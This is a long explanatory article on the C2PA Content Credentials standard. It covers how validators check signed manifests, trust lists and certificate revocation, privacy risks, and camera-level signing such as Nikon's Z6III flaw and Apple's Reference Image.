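2. **Recompute the hashes.** It hashes each assertion and compares the result with the entry in the claim. It rejects the claim if an assertion is missing, or if the manifest contains one that the claim doesn't list. It then hashes the file, leaving out the excluded bytes, and compares the result with the hard binding. Finally it works back through the ingredients and checks each older manifest against the hash that its successor recorded.
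3. **Check the timestamp.** The token has to match this signature and come from an authority that the validator accepts for timestamps. If it does, the validator uses its date for the remaining checks. If not, the validator notes the problem, ignores the token and uses today's date.
4. **Check the certificate and signature.** The validator confirms that the certificate was in date, tries to trace it to an authority on a trust list, and looks for signs that the issuer has revoked it. It then uses the public key in the certificate to verify the signature on the claim. An online query about revocation is optional because it can reveal which file someone is examining.
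5. **Report the result.** The validator returns a set of codes for success, information and failure, covering the active manifest and its ingredients.

From these results, a manifest may reach one of three states, each of which includes the conditions of the one before.

| State | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Well-formed | The manifest follows the rules of the format, with the right assertions for its type and properly described ingredients |
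| Valid | Nobody has changed the manifest since signing, the signature verifies, and the certificate was in date and not revoked |
| Trusted | The certificate traces to an authority that the validator accepts |

A manifest signed with a home-made certificate should therefore be valid but not trusted. The specification is inconsistent on this point, because its step-by-step procedure requires the validator to reject a claim whose certificate it can't trace, and to check the signature only if it hasn't rejected the claim. If a developer followed that procedure literally, no manifest could be valid without also being trusted. The three states make sense only if the validator checks the signature anyway.

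The states apply to manifests. A file counts as valid if its content matches the hard binding and its active manifest is valid or trusted. C2PA advises software not to display information from a manifest or file that fails validation. Software that displays it anyway must include a warning and must not attribute the information to the signer.

### When something has changed

The result of changing one byte in the publisher's file depends on where the byte is.

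| Changed byte | What the validator finds | Code |
|---|---|---|
| In the picture data | The file's hash differs from the hard binding | `assertion.dataHash.mismatch`, or a similar code for other kinds of hard binding |
| In an assertion of the active manifest | The assertion's hash differs from the claim | `assertion.hashedURI.mismatch` |
| In the active manifest's claim | The signature doesn't fit the claim | `claimSignature.mismatch` |
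| In the camera's manifest | Its hash differs from the one the editing program recorded | `ingredient.manifest.mismatch` |
| In the timestamp's own signature | The token fails, so the validator uses today's date | `timeStamp.mismatch`, for information only |
| In the padding beside the active signature | Nothing | None |

The padding is harmless because programs that display the picture ignore it. C2PA makes the signing program responsible for ensuring that any other bytes it excludes are harmless too.

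A mismatch in the picture data doesn't prove tampering. The validator may have used the wrong manifest, for instance one from a separate file with a misleading name, and C2PA acknowledges that software cannot distinguish this error from an altered picture.

The result is less clear when someone edits the photograph in a program that doesn't support C2PA. Suppose the editor had used such a program to remove a person from the camera's JPEG. Many programs drop segments they don't recognise, which would leave the new file with no manifest. The validator would report that it found none, as it would for a photograph from an old camera. Another program might keep the manifest, in which case the hard binding would fail. That would suggest the file had changed, but the validator could not identify the change.

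If the publisher's system then opens the file and signs it, the record resumes with a gap. If the picture arrived without a manifest, the validator reports `ingredient.unknownProvenance`, an informational code rather than a failure. If the picture's hash didn't match, the publisher's system has to store the failed check in its ingredient assertion. In both cases the new active manifest can be valid and trusted, because the publisher's signature covers only what its system received and did. The missing person would not appear in the list of actions.

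### Removing a statement

The camera recorded where the photographer was standing, which she may want to keep private. C2PA allows a later program to redact, or remove, an assertion from an ingredient's manifest. The publisher's system can delete the camera's metadata assertion, list the deletion in its own claim and add an action recording the redaction. The list includes the deleted assertion's path, so a reader can see that camera metadata was removed but not what it contained.

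Redacting (deleting) metadata from a camera's signed manifest doesn't invalidate the camera's signature. The camera signed the claim, which contains only a hash of the metadata, and the claim stays the same. Redaction does change the hash of the whole manifest, so the editing program's ingredient assertion includes a second hash, covering only the camera's signature, which a validator uses after a redaction.

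The old claim still contains the hash of the deleted assertion. If the assertion held only a few predictable facts, someone could recover the location by hashing guesses until one matched. C2PA lets programs add 16 or 32 random bytes to an assertion before hashing it, which makes guessing infeasible as long as the program deletes those bytes too.

No program can redact the list of actions or a hard binding, because readers need them to follow the history and test the file. A program also can't redact an assertion from the manifest it is writing. Redaction removes a whole assertion, so if one assertion contains both the camera's model and its location, the publisher has to remove both or keep both. The publisher also needs to check the camera's thumbnail, because it still shows the uncropped scene, including anyone the editor cropped out for privacy.

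### Keeping the record outside the file

A manifest can also be stored in a separate file. This suits formats with no room for extra data, such as BMP images, and archives that don't want to alter an existing file. It also helps when the manifest would be larger than the content.

The validator then has to find the manifest. It can follow a link in the file's XMP metadata or one that the web server sends with the file. If neither exists, it looks for a file with the same name and the ending `.c2pa`. It then uses the hard binding to confirm that the manifest belongs to the content file. If a link doesn't lead to a manifest, the validator reports the manifest as inaccessible. C2PA also allows soft bindings, which are watermarks or fingerprints that help software find a manifest again after the file has changed.

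Single assertions can also be stored outside the manifest. In the older method, the manifest contains the data's web address and a hash, so any later change can be detected. Version 2.3 added a reference without a hash, for material that may need updating. C2PA doesn't let a program list such a reference among the created assertions, because the signer can't vouch for content that might change later.

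### Live video

A live broadcast has no finished file to hash, and viewers join partway through. Version 2.3 of the C2PA specification provides two methods for live broadcasts, both using the short segments that a streaming service divides its output into.

The simpler method gives each segment its own complete manifest, which repeats the certificates and other details every few seconds. The alternative uses a session key, a temporary key made for the broadcast. The signer lists this key in an ordinary signed manifest, along with proof of holding it. The program then signs each segment with the session key and puts the signature in a small message inside the segment.

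A signature on each segment shows that nobody has altered that segment, but a forger could leave one out or play them in a different order. C2PA therefore requires the program to record either a stream identifier and sequence numbers, or a pointer from each manifest to the one before it. The validator reports a failure if these are inconsistent.

Broadcasters usually compress the same programme several times for different connection speeds, and each compression changes the bytes. Signing therefore has to happen after the last compression, possibly at a distribution company rather than in the broadcaster's studio.

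### Plain text

Text was among the first research problems that NIST listed. Since version 1.4, released in November 2023, C2PA has allowed manifests inside word-processing and e-book files, because these are ZIP archives that can hold several files. A plain text file contains only its characters, so until version 2.3 its manifest had to be stored separately.

Version 2.3 lets a program hide the manifest in the text as invisible Unicode characters called variation selectors. These normally select the form of the character before them, such as a black heart or a red emoji heart. There are 256 of them, one for each possible byte value, so a program can write any data as a string of them.

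The method adds a lot of data to the text. In the usual encoding, each selector takes three or four bytes, so a 10,000-byte manifest becomes almost 40,000 bytes, while the text of a 600-word article takes perhaps 4,000. The selectors are invisible to readers but may affect software that counts characters or limits the length of posts.

The invisible characters travel with the words if someone copies the whole text into a program that preserves them. Copying a single paragraph usually leaves the manifest behind. If the selection does include the manifest, the hard binding fails because the rest of the article is missing. Changing straight quotation marks to curly ones also breaks the binding, and some web forms delete invisible characters. If someone pastes two signed articles into one document, the validator finds two manifests and reports an error. The method therefore suits complete articles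 or official statements that people pass on unchanged, but it does little for quotations, the form in which much text spreads.

### Versions since NIST's report, and ISO

When NIST published AI 100-4 in November 2024, the newest version of the C2PA specification was 2.1, released that September. Version 2.1 introduced the well-formed, valid and trusted states in their present form and made checking ingredients mandatory. C2PA said the release also addressed all publicly disclosed security vulnerabilities.

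Version 2.2, released in May 2025, allows a program to add a timestamp later through an update manifest. This is a short manifest used when the pixels haven't changed, so it has no hard binding of its own and relies on its parent's. A photographer who was offline all day can use one to get a trusted timestamp in the evening, but the timestamp will prove only that the signature existed by then. Version 2.2 also covers files with several parts, such as Android's Motion Photos, which combine a still image with a short video.

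*The C2PA Launches Content Credentials 2.3* (C2PA, 2026) presents live video and plain text as the main additions. Work on both was under way by August 2024, when C2PA (2024) showed a web standards group slides that listed live video and text among its eight task forces. Version 2.3 also covers Ogg Vorbis audio and AVI files larger than two gigabytes, and it has more precise entries for resizing, marking up and watermarking.

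In version 2.0 of its specification, released in January 2024, C2PA removed the standard assertion about whether others may use a file to train AI. Two years later, a European Union consultation still referred to such assertions, and C2PA had to clarify that its specification contains none.

The specification is revised often, so validators can give different results for the same file. A validator has to support only one version, and it may skip elements it doesn't recognise and process the rest. An older validator would find no manifest in a text file that a newer one reads correctly. Since version 2.3, programs can record the specification version and trust list they used, which makes such differences easier to explain.

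It is unclear whether 2.3 is the newest version of the C2PA specification. An anonymous reference site, imgkey's *specifications index*, listed version 2.4 as current in May 2026, but C2PA's news archive contains no announcement of a version after 2.3 up to the end of July.

The C2PA specification has moved closer to becoming an ISO standard, but C2PA's news archive lists no published ISO version. In version 2.1, C2PA made many editorial changes to prepare the text for ISO and improved compatibility with JPEG Trust, a related framework from the committee behind the JPEG format. Some components, including JUMBF, are already ISO standards. Until ISO publishes the specification itself, a law or contract that calls for Content Credentials has to refer to a document that C2PA can revise at any time.

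## Who vouches for the signer, and what does signing reveal?

A manifest counts as trusted only if a validator can trace its signature to an organisation on a trust list. C2PA keeps the main list, so its admission rules largely determine which tools can produce a manifest that passes every check. Manifests can also reveal information about the people who use those tools.

### From a signing key to a trust list

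When a photographer exports a picture from an editing program, the program signs the claim with a private key and puts a chain of certificates in the manifest. In the first certificate, an authority states that the matching public key belongs to the program. Authorities usually sign such certificates with a working key and keep their most valuable key, the root key, offline. The chain therefore includes a second certificate, which the authority signs with the root key to vouch for the working key.

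The root key's certificate normally stays out of the file. If a file could supply its own root, a forger could include a fake one, so the validator needs a copy from elsewhere. A trust list is a list of these root certificates, called trust anchors. The validator uses the anchor to check the working key's certificate, then the working key to check the program's certificate, and then the program's public key to check the claim. Under C2PA's rules, a certificate for signing claims cannot sign other certificates, so a software company that has one cannot use it to issue certificates to others.

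Every validator must include C2PA's list of trust anchors for signers, and C2PA encourages developers to let users add others. A validator may also offer a private "address book" of individual signers. A picture editor who has worked with a freelancer for years could add a certificate the freelancer made herself. The developer can't fill the address book in advance, and each entry covers one signer, who can't vouch for anyone else.

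If the chain doesn't lead to an anchor, the validator reports the code `signingCredential.untrusted`. The message readers see depends on the software. Verify, a free public checking site, displayed C2PA's own sample pictures as issued by an unknown source because the coalition had signed them with a test certificate. When Verify recognises a signer, it shows the certificate owner's name and the time of signing, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*. A hobbyist who made her own certificate and a forger who made one in AFP's name would both be unknown sources. A validator has good reason to withhold the name, since anyone can type any name into a home-made certificate.

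### Checking a photograph years later

A browser checks a bank's certificate when it connects, so the bank can replace an expired certificate and nobody needs the old one again. A news agency can't do this for a photograph, because other people already have copies with the old certificate inside, and someone may want to check one of them ten years later.

A trusted timestamp deals with certificate expiry, but revocation is harder to handle. An authority revokes a certificate that should no longer be trusted, usually because someone has stolen or misused the key. Nikon's certificates were revoked in 2025 after a flaw was found in one of its cameras.

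Suppose an authority issues a certificate for an editing program, valid from 1 January to 31 December 2026. On 10 September a thief copies the private key. The program's maker discovers the theft, and on 20 September the authority revokes the certificate. A validator that knows about the revocation should reach these results in 2030:

| Photograph | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine, signed and timestamped on 15 June | Passes | The timestamp puts the signature before the theft |
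| Genuine, signed on 15 June without a timestamp | Fails | The validator has to use today's date, and the certificate is no longer good |
| Forged, signed and timestamped on 1 October | Fails | The authority had already revoked the certificate |
| Forged, signed and timestamped on 14 September | May pass | The thief had the key, but the authority did not yet know |

The genuine photograph without a timestamp would have started to fail validation on 20 September 2026, although nobody had altered it. C2PA says in its security guidance that software can validate manifests indefinitely, even if the certificate later expires or the authority revokes it, but this applies only to manifests with a trusted timestamp.

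The forgery of 14 September is the most troublesome. C2PA lets an authority apply a revocation only to signatures with certain timestamps, so the authority could backdate the revocation to 10 September. But this would also invalidate the genuine pictures that the program signed in the following ten days, and someone would have to know when the theft took place.

Backdating may not work anyway. C2PA advises signing programs to fetch a signed statement of the certificate's status and store it in the manifest, so that readers don't have to ask the authority. The thief can do this too, and on 14 September the authority will answer that the certificate is good. If the timestamp matches, C2PA's procedure treats the stored statement as conclusive. It calls for an online query only when the file contains no such statement, and that query is optional. A validator that follows the procedure literally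 could therefore keep passing the forgery after the theft is known.

The arrangement relies heavily on time-stamping authorities, for which C2PA keeps a separate list. Their timestamps remain valid after their own certificates expire, and C2PA does not require validators to check those certificates for revocation. Someone who stole such an authority's key could therefore backdate signatures. C2PA could remove the authority from the list, but validators would then ignore all its timestamps, and old photographs that depended on them would fail validation once the signers' certificates had expired. The signers' list handles removals better because each entry can have an end date, so C2PA can stop trusting an authority from a certain day without affecting what it vouched for earlier.

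### Getting onto the list

C2PA added an official trust list to its specification in January 2024, but for more than a year it relied on what C2PA (2025) calls an internally maintained and unofficial list. The Conformance Program, launched on 4 June 2025, replaced that arrangement. It is open to certificate authorities and to makers of generators, which create Content Credentials, and validators, which read them.

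According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, an applicant fills in an expression of interest, signs a legal agreement with C2PA, supplies diagrams and documents, and answers questions from the programme's staff. The maker of a generator must also describe the product's security, including how it creates and stores its keys and how it guards against misconfiguration and abuse. C2PA then adds successful products to a public register, the Conformance Explorer.

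Accounts differ on how independent this assessment is. Shortly before the launch, Scott Perry, a governance consultant who helped design the programme, said that applicants would at first assert their own compliance because there was no "assurance mechanism in place yet", according to Trust over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), an AI-written summary of his talk that he checked. He expected independent attestation to follow. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026), written for organisations that buy such products, calls a listing "an independent signal" that a product implements the standard correctly. In the steps that the Content Authenticity Initiative describes, staff review an applicant's evidence, but no outside laboratory takes the product apart.

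The programme has two of a planned four assurance levels, and the authority writes the level into the product's certificate. A higher level means more confidence that the product's claims reflect its intended behaviour, but it doesn't indicate whether a caption is true. C2PA sets a maximum level for each product, and a particular copy may get a certificate at a lower one. An authority may also ask for proof from a device's hardware before issuing a certificate. Google's Pixel 10 was the first device to reach the higher level.

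Much of the security review depends on where the private key is kept. If a company puts the same key in every copy of its program, one user who extracts it can sign as the company. If each copy creates its own key on the user's computer, malware there may steal it, although the damage is smaller. Many services avoid both problems by keeping the key on a server, which signs whatever the program sends. But anyone who takes over a user's account can then obtain genuine signatures, and the company can stop signing for that user at any time.

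By 14 May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed, and more than 120 other companies had expressed interest. C2PA warned buyers of a queue. The programme had been clearing about five products a month, and at that pace it would take two years to clear one product from each of the interested companies. C2PA expects the pace to increase.

C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, so nobody can join it, but certificates already on it remain usable until they expire. Validators can still accept pictures signed with those certificates under a "legacy trust model", provided that they distinguish them from pictures signed under the new list. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative, Verify was still using only the interim list in February 2026. It would therefore have shown a newly approved product as an unknown source if the product's certificate authority was not on that list.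 C2PA's July guidance describes Verify's results in terms of the new list.

### The tool signs, and a person may add a name

Before 2024 a signer under C2PA could be a person, a company or a piece of software. The coalition says version 2.0 of the specification "no longer has any references to actors as humans or organizations". In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a study for the World Privacy Forum, Kaye and Dixon (2025) report that the drafters wanted to separate how a file was made from who made it.

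A certificate now identifies a product. If a war photographer and a propagandist export pictures from the same program, both files will have a signature that traces to that program's maker, and both will pass validation. The maker's name shows a reader which software recorded the edits, but the company makes no claim about the person who used it. Any statement such as "Maria Lopez took this picture" goes among the gathered assertions, for which the signer takes no responsibility.

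This was not enough for publishers and artists who want credit for their work. In February 2024, a month after version 2.0, the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) started work on an extension that would again identify the people behind a file. The group's *Identity Assertion* lets a named person or organisation document their relationship to a file independently of the program that signed the manifest. CAWG released the first version in 2024 and version 1.2 in 2025. The group is now part of the Decentralized Identity Foundation, which is separate from C2PA.

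For an individual, the extension can work through an identity claims aggregator, a service that collects evidence of who someone is. The photographer proves to the aggregator that she controls certain accounts or has passed identity checks. When she exports a picture, her editing program gets the evidence collected so far from the aggregator and attaches it to the manifest. A reader can then check the program's signature and the identity evidence separately.

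Attaching a verified identity to a picture gives the reader more parties to trust. Adobe's Content Authenticity app, which entered public beta in April 2025, can attach an identity that LinkedIn has verified. LinkedIn relies on firms such as CLEAR and Persona for some of the checking. The name on the picture is only as reliable as the weakest of these identity checks. C2PA's trust list doesn't cover them, because it lists authorities that vouch for products.

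The IPTC, the news industry's standards body, keeps a list of verified news publishers so that readers can tell a broadcaster's certificate from one that somebody else has obtained under a similar name. The IPTC warns that a certificate may stay on the list after the issuing authority has revoked it, and that validators should apply their own rules before trusting one.

### What signing asks of a freelancer

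A freelancer whose phone or editing program is on C2PA's register only has to switch the feature on, and the product signs. She can add her name through a service that supports the CAWG extension, but she has to pass an identity check.

Signing with her own software is much harder. Until the end of 2025, the freelancer could buy a certificate from any authority and ask to join the interim list. The cheapest kind was for signing email, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Getting a signing certificate*, while a document-signing certificate cost more and usually required proof of identity. Since January 2026, conforming products have had to use an authority on C2PA's list, and those authorities check for conformance first. SSL.com, in *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, says it can issue production certificates once a product has passed. DigiCert's *Issue C2PA claim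 signing certificates* sets the same condition for cameras and other devices. The freelancer would have to apply as a software maker, sign a legal agreement, describe her security architecture, and then wait. C2PA was also planning to charge fees, according to Perry's 2025 talk. Otherwise, she is left with a certificate she makes herself.

Critics object that this arrangement shuts out small creators and open-source tools. Open-source developers have a particular difficulty because anyone can download, change and rebuild their programs. They can't put a private key in the published code, and a certificate for the original version provides little assurance about a modified one. They could run a signing server, but that costs money, and a volunteer project would have to guard the key. NIST had already asked whether the price of a certificate would deter freelancers and eyewitnesses. Website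 owners, by contrast, can get free certificates from non-profit authorities such as Let's Encrypt, which automatically check that the applicant controls the web address.

C2PA replies that the list is open to any authority that meets its published policy, and that browsers, Adobe's document software and the European Union's electronic signatures all depend on similar lists. Users can add other signers to their validators. Products outside the programme can still follow the specification, and C2PA suggests that buyers ask the makers for a demonstration. Also, if C2PA admitted every tool without asking how each stores its keys, a forger could get a trusted certificate as easily as a photographer.

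The reply is convincing about authorities but less so about creators. The authorities on a browser's trust list check who controls a website, but nobody inspects the software its owner wrote. The authorities on C2PA's list expect a product assessment before issuing a certificate. The option to add signers by hand will help a picture editor with regular contributors, but few members of the public will use it. The coalition's governance also favours those who can pay. Kaye and Dixon report that only steering committee members, whose membership costs $27,000, can approve the final specification.

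The stakes depend on how people treat content without a trusted credential. In its July guidance, C2PA advises organisations to treat content with missing or invalid credentials "cautiously", whereas NSA and its partners say missing provenance should not by itself count against a file. If C2PA's advice prevails, people who can't or don't want to sign will be at a greater disadvantage.

### What the record gives away

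A record that helps an editor establish where and when a photographer took a picture also helps anyone who wants to find her. Time and place can identify her even without a name, since she may have been the only photographer on a particular roof at noon. If a device has its own certificate, anyone can also see that the pictures signed with it come from the same device, so a holiday photograph posted under the owner's real name can link her to all the others.

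C2PA's main protection is redaction, but deleting a location from the file may not be enough, because some services keep copies elsewhere. Kaye and Dixon note that Adobe's tools can store records in a public, persistent cloud service so that people can recover them after a platform strips the metadata. Suppose a photographer's editing program saves a record containing her location there, and her publisher then redacts the location from the version it releases. Someone could use a fingerprint of the published picture to search the cloud service and read the older record. Kaye and Dixon found few of these external stores in operation, but they quote C2PA's warning that redacted information "may still be accessible".

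NIST warned that looking up a record can also expose people. An employer who suspected a leak could give each recipient of a video a copy that links to a different remote manifest, then see which link a journalist's validator opened. Signing leaves traces too, because the time-stamping authority learns that someone at a certain internet address signed something at that moment.

C2PA can't enforce its opt-in advice, as NIST pointed out, and its wording on users' control has become weaker. In an early version, C2PA assured creators and publishers that they would always control which provenance data a file contained. In later versions, it strongly encourages developers to give them that control. The Conformance Program could in principle make this advice binding, since applicants sign a contract. But C2PA says the program enforces the specification, the certificate policy and the security requirements,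 and a product can satisfy a specification without following all its recommendations.

C2PA also gives buyers advice that conflicts with opt-in. Its July guidance suggests asking vendors whether a tool applies credentials automatically, "without relying on individuals to enable a setting". This is sensible for a government office that wants every AI-made picture to be marked. But if a reporter has the same tool with the same default, it will sign her files without her choosing it.

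Human rights groups have reasons both to want and to fear these records. Kaye and Dixon cite projects that used Content Credentials to authenticate photographs of elections and of damaged heritage sites in conflict zones, where a photograph with a recorded time and place may later serve as evidence. WITNESS, which trains people to document abuses on video, has taken part in C2PA's work on threats and harms and argues that a record should describe how something was made rather than who made it. Redaction would help the filmmaker in the group's scenario only if she knew that her name and email address were in the file and had a program that could remove them.

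Moving identity out of the core standard partly addressed these concerns, and a tool can now produce a trusted record that names nobody. However, an employer, platform or government can still require people to attach a CAWG identity before it accepts their work. Such a requirement becomes more tempting as the credential comes closer to an official identity document. Kaye and Dixon quote Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's content authenticity work, as expecting the extension to eventually support Apple and Google's digital wallets and Estonia's state identity system.

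### C2PA's study of its own harms

C2PA has examined these dangers itself, in the harms modelling that NIST discussed. The coalition wants its standard adopted everywhere, but Kaye and Dixon report that it accepted the standard could accidentally disclose sensitive details, contribute to the enforced suppression of speech and cause people to lose control over their personal information.

The exercise would have limits even if it were more candid. It can identify a harm without estimating how often it happens or whom it affects, and its remedies depend on toolmakers who may never have read them.

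It also covers less than it used to, because decisions have moved elsewhere. A separate foundation now maintains the identity extension, and private companies run the cloud stores and identity checks that determine how much a record reveals. Before the Conformance Program opened, people could only guess how it would affect small creators. Kaye and Dixon did not review it either, because it began as they were finishing their research. A useful next study would follow real files from photographers, including some with reason to hide, and record what a stranger could learn from each file.

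## Can a camera prove that a photograph is real?

A camera's Content Credential can support a stronger claim than an editing program's because the camera creates the original file, while the program can record only its own changes to a file. If the camera signs the original immediately, a recipient has evidence that the picture began as light falling on a sensor.

The idea is older than today's AI tools. Sam Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple's 'Reference Image' Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, writes that he and colleagues at WITNESS began working on it about fifteen years ago, when people were dismissing genuine footage from places such as Syria as fake. They built apps for verifiable photography with the Guardian Project, a group of software developers. They also urged manufacturers to put an "eyewitness mode" on every camera, and spoke to Apple about it in 2016 or 2017 without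 success. Camera makers have since adopted the idea. Women's Agenda's *Phones could soon prove photos are real* lists Google, Nikon, Sony and Canon as using C2PA in cameras, and Apple introduced its own system in September 2026.

### Where the signature goes

A camera has to process its sensor's data to make a good picture. Most sensors sit behind a grid of coloured filters, so each pixel records only red, green or blue light. Software estimates the two missing colours from neighbouring pixels, a step called demosaicing. It then brightens the corners that the lens darkened, adjusts the tones for display and compresses the result. A phone may also merge several exposures or sharpen details with AI.

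The maker has to choose when in this sequence to sign, and the signature will be valid even if someone altered the data before that point.

| Where the signing happens | What someone could alter beforehand |
|---|---|
| In an app that receives a finished file | Anything in the file |
| In the camera, after processing | The sensor's data on the way to the processor, or the picture during processing |
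| In the sensor, before processing | The scene in front of the lens |

An app's signature is the weakest because it would show only that the file had passed through that app, as IlSoftware.it's *Apple Reference Image firma le foto* points out. Signing in the camera after processing is better, but Apple (2026), in a paper on its own design, describes two attacks on it. Someone could feed false pixels into the connection between the sensor and the processor, or take over the operating system and change the picture before the camera signs it. Signing the raw sensor data blocks both attacks, but the recipient can't view that data, and whoever turns it into a picture could alter it then.

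The signature's security also depends on where the camera stores its private key. A thief could copy a key from ordinary memory, but a secure chip creates the signature internally and never releases the key, so the thief would need the camera itself. However, the chip signs whatever data the rest of the camera sends it, so protecting the key does not verify the data.

### How the cameras compare

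Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first camera sold with Content Credentials. Sony has offered signing to news organisations since that year, and Nikon and Google followed in 2025.

| Device | Where the signing key sits | What the owner has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Leica M11-P | A dedicated chip in the camera | Turn on signing in the menu |
| Sony's supported cameras | The camera's main chipset | Install a licence |
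| Nikon Z6III | The camera, with a certificate from Nikon's cloud service | Register and install the certificate |
| Google Pixel 10 | A separate security chip | Nothing, because the camera app signs by default |
| iPhone 18 Pro | The sensor, with a second key in the phone's security processor | Add Reference mode and select it before shooting |

When Samsung launched the Galaxy S25 in January 2025, it described Content Credentials as a label for pictures made or edited with the phone's AI features. An ordinary photograph would have no such record, so the S25 marks synthetic content but does little to show that an ordinary photograph is real.

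The Pixel 10 signs photographs by default, so it signs the most with the least effort from the user. A passer-by who photographs an accident is unlikely to have turned signing on beforehand, so a camera that leaves it off by default will miss many of the pictures that people later dispute. However, signing by default is hard to reconcile with C2PA's advice that people should opt in. Google reduces the privacy risk by giving each picture its own key and certificate, so strangers can't use the signatures to link the owner's pictures.

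### Nikon's Z6III

Nikon's experience in 2025 shows how a camera can go wrong without anyone stealing a key. Its firmware update of 27 August added Content Credentials to the Z6III, a camera for enthusiasts and professionals. The service was still in beta, but Nikon aimed it mainly at media organisations and at creators whose work requires a high level of trust.

About a week later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that the camera could sign a picture it had not taken. The Z6III can combine several raw files into one photograph. A Nikon Rumors contributor who goes by Horshack found that one of those files could come from a Z6III without C2PA enabled. The signing camera merged the files, and the result passed authentication checks.

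In his first experiment, the imported picture was a photograph of a screenshot. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) later described a worse case, in which the signed file was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image. The cryptography worked correctly in both cases, but the firmware wrongly treated an imported file as part of a new exposure, so a better-protected key would not have helped.

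On 5 September Nikon announced that it had "temporarily suspended" the service, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025), though Nikon's notice did not describe the flaw. Nikon later confirmed that it would revoke every C2PA certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

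Neither step reached the people most likely to abuse the flaw. The suspension stopped photographers from installing new certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's cloud service, which would remove the certificate. A forger had good reason never to connect, though an honest photographer probably would sooner or later.

Revocation works only if validators check for it, and these did not. C2PA's open-source software included code for the check, but the standard procedure didn't use it, according to heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication*. Heise online's commentary *Photo news* noted that other checking sites went on accepting the false pictures. Nikon could not fix this because it doesn't run those sites. C2PA makes online revocation checks optional to protect readers' privacy, but without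 them, validators can keep accepting false pictures, as they did in the Nikon case.

The same measures also affected honest users' photographs. A validator that ignored revocation would accept both their pictures and the forgeries, while one that enforced it would accept only pictures, genuine or forged, with a trusted timestamp from before the revocation. Nikon suspended the service after only nine days, so probably few people lost a useful record. If a camera had been signing photographs for five years before anyone found such a flaw, the damage to news archives could be severe.

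It is unclear whether the Nikon Authenticity Service has returned. heise online expected a lasting repair to need new firmware, and as of September 2025 Nikon had given no timetable for it. Nikon's product page for the service lists the Z6III as compatible from 27 August 2025, but that date is before the suspension, so the listing doesn't confirm a return.

### Apple's digital negative

Apple announced Reference Image on 9 September 2026 for the main camera of the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max. It signs the data inside the sensor, before any processing, and signs again after a cloud service has turned the data into a picture.

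The process starts in the factory, where each sensor generates a private key that it never releases, and Apple certifies the matching public key. Apple also records which sensor belongs to which phone. According to Engadget's *Here's how the iPhone 18 Pro's Apple Reference Image tech works*, this is meant to stop someone from removing a genuine sensor and using it elsewhere to produce fakes.

When the owner selects Reference mode, the sensor restarts in a special state. It signs the pixel data as soon as it captures them, and its firmware cannot modify the data. An imported file like Horshack's would not have this signature. The phone's security processor signs a few values that come from elsewhere in the phone, such as the focal length and the limits of the digital zoom. Apple says these values can't change the pixels.

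Apple also tries to establish when someone took the picture. Every 15 minutes on average, the phone requests a signed token from Apple's timestamp service and keeps the latest one. It requests another after an exposure, so the photograph must date from between the two. If the phone receives a token at 14:02, the owner takes a picture at 14:10 and the next token arrives at 14:11, a viewer will know that the picture dates from those nine minutes.

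The first token is the more unusual feature because a C2PA timestamp sets only the latest date a photograph could have been taken. Someone could take a photograph in March, keep the camera offline until September, get a timestamp then and present the picture as new. On an iPhone, the signed data would include the March token, so the viewer would see a six-month window for when the picture was taken.

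If the earlier token fails verification, Apple uses 31 March 2026 instead, because the feature did not exist before then. If the later token is missing, Apple uses the time when its servers develop the picture.

Apple calls the signed data a secure digital negative. The phone stores it in DNG, a common format for raw photographs, and the owner can keep it indefinitely or pass it to someone else to develop. To develop it, the owner uploads it to Private Cloud Compute, a set of Apple servers that process users' data without letting Apple's staff see them. The servers check both signatures, confirm that the sensor and the phone belong together, and check the timestamps. They then do the minimum processing needed to make a JPEG, which Apple signs. The phone moves the negative to the deleted photos folder and erases it after 30 days unless the owner restores it.

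The photographer ends up with an ordinary photograph, which she can crop, brighten or retouch, and a reference image, which nobody can change without breaking Apple's signature. The reference image will probably look duller because Apple processes it so little. A viewer can switch between the two in Apple's Photos app to see what has changed. The Indian Express' *What is Reference Image* reports that Apple is also letting other developers display reference images in their apps.

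If the Truth Social picture of the ceremony in Washington had come with a reference image, a reader could have looked for the missing glove there instead of in an agency's photographs. But whoever posts an altered picture decides whether to attach the original. Khaleej Times' *Can Apple's new iPhone feature detect celebrity deepfakes?* (2026) notes that a picture without a reference image may still be genuine, since it may come from another device or have lost its metadata.

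### Revocation without naming the photographer

Apple expects some forgeries to get through. Its servers use a neural network to estimate whether each negative's data look like the output of an Apple sensor. They record a confidence score for the picture and update a running score for the sensor. *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces passages from Apple's paper in which the company says it can revoke single photographs or all photographs from one sensor. This is a clear improvement on Nikon's situation, where the company had to withdraw every certificate it had issued. Apple also supplies the software that displays the pictures, so it is better placed than Nikon to make sure that viewers' devices check for revocation.

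Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, praises this capacity to respond to failure. He also accepts Apple's decision to keep the neural network private, because a forger could use a published model to practise. But secrecy can harm honest users. If a damaged sensor drifted from the expected pattern, its owner could lose all her reference images because of a score she could not examine.

Apple keeps each phone anonymous by putting the same Apple signature on every reference image, so outsiders can't use the signature to connect two pictures from one phone. The system also doesn't record a location. Apple does keep a private record linking sensors to images, which it needs to revoke a sensor's pictures. Engadget reports that the service holding that record can't access the images.

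InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) summarises developers' objections from the forums Hacker News and Reddit, including that the anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. That is true, but a photographer in danger is still protected from strangers who examine her pictures, because the file no longer points to her device. She has to rely on Apple to keep its records separate and to resist a government that demands them.

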